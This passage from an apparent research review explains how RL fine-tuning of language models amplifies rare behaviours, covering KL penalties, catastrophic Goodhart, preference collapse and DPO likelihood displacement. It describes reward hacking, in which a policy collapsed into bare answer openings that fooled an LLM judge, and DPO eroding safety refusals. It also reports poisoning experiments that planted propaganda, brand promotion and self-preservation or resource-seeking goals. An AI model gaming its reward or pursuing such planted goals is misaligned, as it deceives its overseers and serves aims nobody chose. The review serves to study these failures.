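where θ₀ is the starting logit. At the start θ equals θ₀, so the penalty has no effect. It begins to matter only as the behaviour spreads. With a bonus of 1 and β = 1/12, the optimum is 94 per cent. Under the ordinary gradient, going from one in 10,000 to one half takes about 11,000 units of training, compared with 10,017 without a penalty. Under the natural gradient it takes 17.5 units instead of 9.2.

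The penalty therefore does little to slow the early growth of a rare behaviour. An ordinary-gradient run that stops after 5,000 units leaves the behaviour at about one in 5,000 with or without the penalty, and a longer run would take it most of the way to 94 per cent. (The later section on planted "canary" behaviours covers how much a penalty weakened amplification in a real training run.)

Simulations of the optimum can also miss rare behaviours. Aouad and colleagues approximated the tilt by reweighting a pool of 8,192 responses to each prompt. Fewer than 1 per cent of such pools would contain a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, and reweighting can't add it to pools that lack it.

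The penalty can still reduce reward hacking in general. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, in line with the results of Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier. But a penalty can improve the average answer without preventing a rare behaviour that earns a large enough bonus.

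### Catastrophic Goodhart

Under a penalty of strength β, a behaviour that starts with probability p0 needs a reward bonus of about β ln(1/p0) to reach a probability of one half. So whether the penalty can contain very rare behaviours depends on how fast the highest scores rise as responses get rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if these scores rise fast enough, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model.

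Their result concerns heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. A reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1 has a heavy tail. Its average is 1.5, but one response in a billion scores above 1,000.

The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses score more than t, so they add at least c to the average reward, however high the threshold is. The KL cost is at most about

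(c/t) · ln(1/P(reward > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases. For an exponential tail the logarithm equals t, and the cost stays near c. With c = 10, the costs are:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost with the 1/x³ tail | KL cost with the e^(−x) tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
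| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the second row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model 99,999 times out of 100,000, but the remaining response raises its average proxy reward by at least 10 points. If true quality has a light tail, a policy with such a small divergence can't be much better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues named this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the tilt formula, Z is infinite, so no finite β gives the penalised objective a maximum.

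This amplification is unusual because the extreme response becomes ten million times more likely in the first row but still appears in only one answer in 100. It affects the average because its score is so large.

Light tails are safer only if the reward model's error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the two are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper bound, then quality rises without limit as β approaches zero, so a weaker penalty helps. But independence is a strong assumption. A reward model might, for example, make large errors on middling answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then finds middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, even if the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

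### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that a model using it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, while its average reward would be only about 0.02 points higher.

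That is reassuring for those two models, but 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about responses that occur once in a million, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light tails also don't explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

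In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially. They raised the size of each reward score to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign, which stretches the extremes without changing the ranking of any two responses. Then they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty, and checked its answers with a stronger reward model. With the stretched scores, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed as the trained model drifted from its starting point. When they replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily, the ratings rose and levelled off.

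This transformation would not affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. More generally, Zhang and colleagues show that best-of-N is less exposed to heavy tails because it limits how much more likely any response can become. In a second experiment, they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, and heavier tails appeared without any stretching. The evidence suggests that tails are light on ordinary text but can become heavier when a policy is exploiting the reward model. Both experiments used another reward model as a proxy for true quality, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

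With current methods, developers would probably notice responses with such extreme scores. Training has to sample a response before it can reinforce it, and a score of 1,000 among scores that average 1.5 is easy to flag automatically. With the 1/x³ tail, even a run of 100 million rollouts has only about a one in ten chance of sampling such a response at its starting rate. This protection would be weaker against a system that could work out which response would score highly without first trying it. A bonus of one or two points can also make a rare behaviour common without standing out in the logs.

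The theorem also proves only that these policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a real run would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. GRPO's rescaling provides some protection because it caps the advantage of a single outlier, but it did not prevent the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw under GRPO.

### Preference collapse

If a penalty holds back rare bad behaviours, it will hold back rare good ones too. Xiao and colleagues show that this can make a policy ignore what many people prefer, even if the reward model represents their preferences perfectly.

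Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and 60 per cent of raters prefer tea to coffee. The Bradley-Terry model gives tea a bonus of ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. If the starting model suggests each drink half the time, the optimum at β = 1 suggests tea 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. But if the starting model suggests tea only 1 per cent of the time, the optimum suggests it 1.5 per cent of the time. Training raises the rate, but the low starting rate almost completely outweighs the majority's preference. In the extreme case, a starting rate of zero stays at zero. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

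A weaker penalty doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.1, tea rises from 1 per cent to 37 per cent. But if the starting model is evenly split, the same β raises tea to 98 per cent, even though 40 per cent of raters prefer coffee. No single β matches the raters in both cases, because a large β preserves the starting model's imbalance and a small one exaggerates the majority's preference.

The penalty gives a minority response little protection because KL divergence increases much less when the model drops a rare behaviour than when it makes that behaviour universal. If the starting model shows a behaviour 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is 2.3 nats when the behaviour becomes universal and only 0.1 when it is eliminated. If the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, eliminating the behaviour would make it infinite. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In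 Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for best-of-N in both directions. For N = 1,000, they are 5.9 nats in the usual direction and 992 in the other.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the conditions that produce collapse in Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared the starting model's probabilities for them. One response was often overwhelmingly likelier than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. The comparison is weaker evidence about opinions, because the probability of one exact answer doesn't show how often the model expresses the same view in other words. To show that a minority view disappears, researchers would have to count all the answers that express it.

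Xiao and colleagues' attempt to remove the bias also shows why the KL penalty is useful. They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied output and does not depend on the starting model. In theory, the policy should then match the reward model's preferences exactly, but OPT-1.3B produced mostly meaningless text. Its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) was 2,344, compared with 7.14 under the KL penalty. Llama 2 was much less affected, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48. Almost all possible strings are gibberish, and the KL penalty discourages them because the starting model gives each one a tiny probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore added the starting model back to their method to rule out responses to which it gives a very low probability.

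## Can a behaviour be too rare for training to find?

On-policy training can reinforce only the responses it samples, so it cannot reinforce a response with a probability of exactly zero. Language models hardly ever assign exact zeros, though, so in practice reinforcement depends on whether a behaviour appears often enough in the rollouts a developer can run. Many behaviours are too rare for a given run to find directly, but training can reach some of them indirectly.

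### Exact zeros and finite samples

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that every correct response the trained policy can produce already had a non-zero probability under the starting model.

As they acknowledge, this rarely rules anything out, because a softmax gives every possible string a probability above zero. But the sampling rules can still reduce some probabilities to exactly zero. Top-p sampling at 0.95, for example, keeps only the most likely next tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. A developer who generates rollouts this way excludes many responses that would otherwise have some chance of being sampled.

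The first version of the paper suggests a practical cutoff of about one in 10,000 for a single completion, but any cutoff depends on the number of samples. If a behaviour doesn't appear in n samples, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). For 8,192 samples, that is about one in 2,700. A behaviour with that rate would appear about 37 times in a run with 100,000 rollouts on similar prompts.

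The same version gives an upper bound meant to show that a tight KL budget keeps rare completions rare. The bound on their new probability includes the term √(2δ), where δ is the budget in nats. This term reaches 1 at half a nat, so the bound doesn't limit the probability at budgets of that size or larger.

### When rewards hardly vary

Sampling a behaviour occasionally may not be enough. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any prompt

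size of the gradient ≤ 6Lγ · s^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses. If nearly all the responses a policy is likely to write earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if a much better response exists. A similar result holds for PPO.

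A rare behaviour adds very little to s. If it has a rate p and a bonus Δ, and nothing else affects the reward, then

s = Δ√(p(1 − p))

which is 0.01 for a bonus of 1 and a rate of one in 10,000, compared with 0.5 for a rate of one in two. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and the actual push can be much smaller. Between those two rates, s^(2/3) falls by a factor of 14, while the push on a single logit, p(1 − p)Δ, falls by a factor of 2,500.

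With a learned reward model, other features also make scores vary, so the gradient doesn't vanish. But if this other variation has a standard deviation of 1, the rare behaviour raises the total standard deviation only to 1.00005. The policy learns quickly on such a prompt, but almost everything it learns is about other features.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on seven text-generation datasets with two small, older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied. In two of those three, the more a prompt's rewards varied before reinforcement learning, the more its average reward changed afterwards, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46. The correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised fine-tuning.

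A short round of supervised fine-tuning solved the problem, but a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not. For some datasets, fine-tuning on demonstrations for 1 per cent of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96 per cent of the reward it achieved with demonstrations for every prompt.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that when the variance of the reward is low, the gradient starts small and grows slowly, so the time needed for a given improvement rises at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). This applies even to a perfectly accurate reward model, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses, not on how far apart it scores them.

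The paper's experiments trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models and measured true quality with a stronger one. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Some less accurate ones ranked the policy's own answers correctly just 59 to 66 per cent of the time but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, and true quality rose faster under them. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

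So a reward model that spreads its scores widely teaches fast, and that includes teaching its mistakes. How fast also depends on the policy. One of the paper's proofs uses a reward model that gives a high score to a single response. A policy that sometimes writes this response learns it quickly, but a policy that almost never writes it can take arbitrarily long. The same bias could therefore become conspicuous in one starting model and never appear in another. (GRPO's rescaling compensates for low variance within a group, but a group that doesn't contain the behaviour has nothing to rescale.)

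### Do verifiable rewards teach new solutions?

The most direct evidence about practical limits comes from mathematics and coding problems, where an automatic check can detect one success among thousands of attempts. Researchers usually report pass@k (success in at least one of k attempts). A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues started the debate about these limits. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the study found that reinforcement learning often improved pass@1 but did not expand, and sometimes narrowed, the set of problems a model could solve given many attempts. This suggests that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

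In the latest version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues compared eight models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting models. They drew between 256 and 16,384 responses per question from each model and recorded which questions it solved at least once. ProRL-1.5B-v2, the product of an unusually long training run, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388. The other seven trained models also lost more questions than they gained.

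Chance alone would produce some losses and gains, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts will often fail to solve it in another 8,192. But these should roughly balance, and 175 losses against 48 gains is too lopsided to be chance. For one of the 14-billion-parameter models, which had 23 losses and 16 gains, chance is a reasonable explanation.

The results also include large increases from very low starting rates. Four tasks from a collection of puzzles called Reasoning Gym illustrate the range. The figures are percentages of questions solved by an earlier ProRL model and its starting model:

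| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Starting model, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12 | 96 | 100 (2,048 attempts) | 100 |
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 100 (8,192) | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 90 (4,096) | 100 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 40 (1,024) | 30 |

On the 20-vertex task, the starting model solved 2.3 per cent of questions within eight attempts, which suggests that a few attempts in a thousand succeed. Training raised that share to 88 per cent. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because ProRL had learned the answer format the checker required from training on Reasoning Gym data. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the answer extraction to reduce this advantage, but they still list better formatting as a possible cause.

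The losses are harder to explain than the gains. Under the ideal reweighting described in the previous section, a pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor of at least one. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k therefore cannot fall on any question. It did fall, so real training must differ from the ideal, perhaps because it uses finite samples or because questions share parameters.

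Supervised fine-tuning did not have the same drawback. Wu and colleagues compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and dataset. On the Minerva mathematics questions, DAPO did better with one attempt (40.8 per cent against 36.0), but supervised fine-tuning did better with 256 (66.9 against 55.2). The base model solved 63.2 per cent with 256 attempts. Demonstrations can contain solutions that the model would seldom have sampled, so the model can learn them without first having to produce them itself.

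### The case that training can go further

ProRL argued in 2025 that earlier studies had concentrated on fields such as mathematics, where the starting models were already heavily trained, and that long training runs can teach a model new solutions in areas where it starts out weak. Results on the 20-vertex task support this, as do results on two other puzzles, where the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts.

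*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments supporting a mechanism in which training makes the model more reliable at simple subtasks it can already sometimes solve, and the model then combines them into solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 40 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 35 per cent of the time, without ever having been rewarded for solving it.

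*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* addresses the same obstacle. Every rollout fails on the problems that most need new methods, so those problems provide no reward signal. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and then combined it with its base model. Both models were given the same text. Wherever their top-ranked next tokens differed, the combination used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5 per cent of the accuracy that training had added on 120 competition problems.

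With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of problems, the trained model 61.4 per cent and the base model 61.6 per cent. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The result suggests that a model can become more accurate while losing less variety than usual, so pass@k for the trained model alone may understate how much it learned in training. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the result doesn't show that training created solutions the base model could never have found.

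Most of the models in these studies have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and a larger system with many more rollouts can find rarer solutions. The studies establish that ordinary training often misses or loses rare successes, but not that there is a fixed rate below which it must fail.

### From solutions to habits

A rare solution to one problem has far fewer chances to appear than a rare habit that can occur on any problem. Zhang and colleagues trained for 460 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, for a total of about 471,000 rollouts. The dataset has some 17,000 problems, so each received only about 28 rollouts. If the starting model solves a particular problem once in 2,700 attempts, there is a 1 per cent chance that any of those 28 rollouts succeeds. A stylistic habit that occurs at the same rate on every problem would appear about 170 times during the run.

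A habit is also easier to produce than a proof, because many different strings count as the habit, while a proof may need dozens of correct steps in order. The pass@k studies therefore probably overstate how hard it is for training to find a habit. But a habit usually raises the reward much less than a correct answer does, and this bonus has to stand out from other variation in scores. By the estimate given earlier, after 170 appearances a bonus of about 0.15 standard deviations is twice the size of the noise.

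In the same training run, for example, the reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, with nothing for style. Yet the trained model consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and 16 responses to the same problem had only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The trained model also used "Wait" about once in 1,100 tokens, up from once in 11,000.

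The opening seems to have been useful. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and gave it no other help, its accuracy rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent. That is a bonus of roughly 0.06 on the training scale, if the effect was similar on the training problems. Simple rules that inserted "Wait" after a formula cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent, so that word may help only where the trained model would put it. Training can therefore produce a conspicuous new habit even when the reward has no bias towards it, and counting a word doesn't show whether it helps.

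### Routes to a behaviour that training doesn't sample

Training can reach a very rare behaviour through intermediate steps if each step earns some reward. Suppose a policy gives a polite compliment in one answer in 100, turns one compliment in 100 into warm praise, and turns one case of warm praise in 100 into extravagant flattery, so that extravagant flattery starts at one answer in a million. If each step has its own logit and earns one point, the ordinary gradient takes a little over 300 units of training to make extravagant flattery appear in half of all answers. If the complete sequence earned three points and the parts earned nothing, it would take about 115,000 units. A learned reward model that gives a higher score for each increase in warmth rewards the separate steps, whereas a test suite that only passes or fails an answer rewards only the complete sequence. The reward model can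 therefore more easily lead a policy to extremes that the starting model almost never showed.

A prompt can also make the behaviour much more likely. In the earlier example, a playful system prompt raised the rate of otter comparisons from one in a million to one in 50. On those prompts, the standard deviation that a bonus of 1 contributes then rises from 0.001 to 0.14, and the chance that a group of 16 rollouts includes an otter comparison rises from one in 62,500 to 28 per cent. Demonstrations can have a similar effect on every prompt. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 1 per cent of prompts got stalled training to progress again. The same kind of fine-tuning could make a bad habit common enough to reinforce if the demonstrations contained it. The next section covers experiments with contaminated data.

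Because behaviours share parameters, training can also make an unsampled behaviour more or less likely. In the earlier example, rewarding animal comparisons also made otters more common. The composition of skills works in a similar way. The losses that Wu and colleagues found may too, because an update that helps on one question can lower the probability of a correct answer to another.

### Responses that nobody sampled or scored

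DPO uses no rollouts, so the strict claim doesn't apply to it. Its loss depends on how much likelier the preferred response becomes relative to the rejected one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that this loss doesn't directly constrain either response's probability, or where any lost probability goes. Both responses can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

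Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained small models to prefer one one-word answer over another on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

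The cause is how a model represents words. Suppose it gives each word one number for how affirmative it is (1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never") and multiplies that number by an internal value h to get the word's logit. The logit of "No" then exceeds that of "Never" by 0.5h, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises h. When h rises by 1, the logit of "Never" falls by 1.5, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. The loss improves, but the model moves towards "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer. Real models use thousands of such numbers, but Razin and colleagues prove that similar representations of the preferred and rejected responses have this effect in general.

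DPO can also undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred response. The supervised term does help, though. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the probability of preferred responses stayed almost flat with such a term, although it did not test the same training without one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for changes to the loss that avoid the problem.

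Displacement shows that training can promote a response that no one sampled or scored, but it may seldom promote a very rare one. The responses promoted in the examples were obvious ones, such as answering "Yes" to a question about agreement or complying instead of refusing. Other research suggests that the lost probability tends to go to responses that are already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found that, in a small Pythia model, probability became concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about, while unlikely responses lost disproportionately more. DPO is therefore more likely to make a one-in-a-million habit rarer than more common, unless the habit's internal representation happens to lie in the direction that training pushes.

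## What do experiments show when the starting rate of a behaviour is known?

To test the predictions above, researchers have to measure how often a model shows a behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. Some use supervised fine-tuning to instil the behaviour so that they can control its starting rate. In the experiments with learned rewards, most behaviours with a measured starting rate already appeared in at least one in ten answers. Evidence about rarer behaviours comes mainly from experiments with verifiable rewards.

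### A keyword that came with better answers

The main experiment in *Alignment Tampering* produced the reward model mentioned earlier, which favoured the word "AI". The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to use the word by fine-tuning it on answers from GPT-4.1-mini. For prompts containing the phrase "can you", half of these answers were accurate, safe and full of mentions of "AI", and the other half were harmful and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model used the word in 42.4 per cent of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8 per cent of the rest. On an ordinary mix of prompts, about a fifth of which contain the phrase, the starting rate was 19.4 per cent.

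The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness, harmlessness and similar qualities, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. But "AI" appeared only in the better answer in 41.2 per cent of the preference pairs, and only in the worse answer in 0.12 per cent. When 20 people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the imbalance was similar, at 36.1 per cent against 1.3 per cent.

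PPO against a reward model trained on these pairs raised the keyword's rate from 0.19 to 1.00, as did DPO directly on the pairs. Best-of-16 raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The answers also improved, so a developer who tracked only their quality would have judged the training run successful.

The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this, because PPO used a β of only 0.001. The reward model scored answers with the keyword 0.61 points higher on average than answers with similar content but no keyword. Dividing this difference (Δ) by β gives about 610, so the tilt formula puts the optimum at practically 100 per cent even for a behaviour that starts at one in a million.

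If answers with the keyword had always beaten answers without it, the starting rates of 42.4 and 11.8 per cent would have led to a final rate of about 89 per cent. Best-of-16 fell short of that, either because some answers without the keyword won or because many prompts hardly ever elicited it. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. When the researchers planted the habit without the trigger phrase, so that the keyword was about equally common with and without the phrase, best-of-16 raised the rate from 45.4 to 97.2 per cent.

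The researchers also planted nine more serious biases, each in a separate model. Three were propaganda (for sexism, populism and militarism), and three promoted a brand (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike). The last three were goals that would help an AI system pursue almost any other goal: preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning. All nine became more common under best-of-N, the only method the researchers tried on them.

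### Does the reward model have to be biased?

*Alignment Tampering* repeated the best-of-N test with the four outside reward models that don't favour the keyword "AI". Between answers with similar content, these models gave the higher score to the one with "AI" in only 13 to 30 per cent of cases. Best-of-N still made the keyword more common with all four.

The scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, show how this happened. When answers had similar content, the keyword lowered the score by an average of 4.5 points. But among the policy's own answers, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher because they were much better answers. This is the covariance described in the section on policy updates. A behaviour spreads if it accompanies high-scoring answers, even when it lowers the score itself.

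The same was largely true of the biased reward model. Among the policy's own answers, those with "AI" scored about 8.5 points higher than the rest. Between similar answers, the keyword added only 0.61 points, about 7 per cent of that difference, so most of the pressure towards the keyword came from the quality of the answers that contained it.

A control experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained one policy whose answers with the keyword were only slightly better than its other answers, and another for which the two were about equally good. Best-of-16 raised the keyword rate from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent for the first policy but did not raise it for the second. Separating the keyword from quality therefore removed the effect, partly because there was no longer a quality difference to make GPT-4.1 prefer answers with the keyword, and the reward model no longer learned to favour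 it.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations to test how a biased reward model affects an ordinary policy. The keyword was not associated with better answers in these policies, and selecting answers with an unbiased reward model made it slightly rarer. The researchers then trained new reward models on the tampered preference pairs and used PPO to train the policies against them. At the checkpoint with the best answers, the keyword's rate had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in the Qwen model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the Llama model.

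This test is the closest in the paper to normal training against a biased reward model, and its effect is far smaller than the main result. The researchers chose the checkpoint for the quality of its answers, so the rates might have risen further by the end of training. But a rise from 19 to 100 per cent needed a policy in which the keyword was correlated with quality, which the researchers had to engineer. They say it is still an open question whether such a correlation arises in standard training.

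A little contaminated data may be enough to bias a reward model, though. In another test, the researchers took an ordinary preference dataset and added pairs in which only the better answer contained the keyword. Best-of-N amplified the keyword when these pairs made up 5 per cent of the dataset.

### A preference that barely reached the policy

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, found a much weaker effect. They wanted to detect whether a company trains its models on documents that users upload in confidence. An auditor would put a marker in some documents and give approving feedback when an answer to a question about one of them contains an odd pattern. The auditor would later check whether the company's model connects the marker with the pattern. The patterns were a sequence of emojis, repeated punctuation or a meaningless string of capital letters such as "ZXYPRKLMQST".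 During training, the question also contained an instruction to insert the pattern if the marker was present.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with small open models. The marked examples made up 1 per cent of the data, and the feedback was only slightly biased. A reasonable answer normally had a 60 per cent chance of approval. In a marked example, including the pattern shifted this chance by about 10 percentage points. A reward model that fitted these labels exactly would therefore score an answer with the pattern higher when the marker was present by

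ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.44

The actual differences were 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on a meeting-summary dataset. The reward models had fully learned the planted preference.

The policies had hardly learned this preference. After PPO or GRPO, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by about 0.08 nats on the first dataset and 0.12 on the second, making the pattern 8 and 13 per cent more likely. Chen and colleagues divide these increases by the reward differences to get 17 and 23 per cent, and describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel that passes on only part of the reward model's preference.

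That percentage is hard to interpret because it divides nats by points of reward. If a developer doubled every score and also doubled β, the optimum would stay the same but the percentage would halve. Chen and colleagues also compared one answer's score with and without the marker, whereas training compares different answers to the same prompt. They didn't report how often the policies wrote the pattern, so the experiment has no starting or final rate in the usual sense.

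The effect was real, however. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies with access to the documents and 50 without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the policies trained without the documents, the test correctly flagged 67 per cent of those trained with them on the first dataset and 60 per cent on the second. Some policies showed a clear effect and others showed none, even though they were trained the same way.

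### Why did one habit take over while the other barely grew?

Part of the contrast comes from how the two papers report their results. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 19.4 to 100 per cent is 1.64 nats. The ordinary policies trained against the biased reward model gained 0.76 nats (Qwen) and 0.31 nats (Llama), and the canary patterns gained 0.08 and 0.12. The canary effect is therefore between about a tenth and a third of the effect in the ordinary policies, a much smaller gap than "converged to 100 per cent" and "barely detectable" suggest.

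The KL penalty is too weak to explain the attenuation, although Chen and colleagues say the attenuation is consistent with it. They set its coefficient β to 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. With a bonus Δ of 0.48, Δ/β would be at least 12, enough to multiply a behaviour's odds by more than 160,000 at the optimum. So either the policies stopped far short of that optimum on the training prompts, or what they learned there did not carry over to the test.

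Both are likely. The keyword could earn its reward on any prompt, while the pattern could earn one on only 1 per cent of them. When Chen and colleagues reduced that share to 0.5 per cent, the effect weakened, and at 0.1 per cent it almost disappeared. The policy also made just one pass through the data. As for carrying over, the test put the marker in new documents but kept their original questions, apparently without the instruction to write the pattern. The policy may have learned to follow that instruction more reliably without learning to write the pattern unprompted. (The next section looks at habits that spread to prompts where they were never rewarded.)

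The starting rates were also very different. In *Alignment Tampering*, the keyword appeared in roughly three of every 16 answers before training began, whereas a model almost never writes "ZXYPRKLMQST" unless someone asks it to. Chen and colleagues found that patterns built from very rare symbols have almost no chance of appearing in a rollout, while a common word gives a weak signal because the reward model can't easily link it to the marker. They settled on strings that the model could copy from the instruction.

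The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed. Separating these effects would require giving a model the same habit at several starting rates while keeping the reward model and the share of rewarded prompts fixed, which neither paper did.

### Answers that stopped after the opening words

The next case arose by accident while Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a policy to answer questions with known answers (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the reference answer and replied yes or no, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. This is a learned reward because a language model makes the decision, although researchers often call it verifiable because it uses a reference answer.

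In one run the policy collapsed into writing only the opening of an answer, such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept marking these openings as correct. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how often various judges accept such responses. On test questions from many subjects, the judge from the collapsed run accepted "Thought process:" 67.0 per cent of the time, "Solution" 69.2 per cent and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 70.5 per cent. It accepted a single blank space about half the time. On the same questions, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" 28.9 per cent of the time and Claude 4 accepted it 0.5 per cent.

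These figures help to explain the collapse. If the acceptance rates were similar on the training questions, an empty opening received about 0.7 points on average. Switching to empty openings would raise the reward of a policy that answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, but lower the reward of one that answers 90 per cent correctly. The same judge could therefore train a strong policy safely but cause a weak one to collapse, or cause a strong one to collapse when the questions get harder.

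The collapse doesn't show how rare a behaviour can be before training fails to find it, because Zhao and colleagues did not control the starting rate. The openings are ordinary first words for a language model, and the only unusual step is ending the text there. Such a response is probably much easier to find by sampling than a meaningless string of 11 letters, where every letter is unlikely.

### Sixty runs from one model

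In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B on rewards it gave its own answers. The model answered a question, usually about itself or a moral dilemma, and then responded to a follow-up question by choosing a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Each run lasted 600 steps and used 2,400 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 38,400 rollouts per run. Zhong did 60 runs, all from the same starting model and with the same prompts in the same order. In half the runs, Zhong told the model in the follow-up question that it could use the reward to shape itself, and in the other half only asked for a grade.

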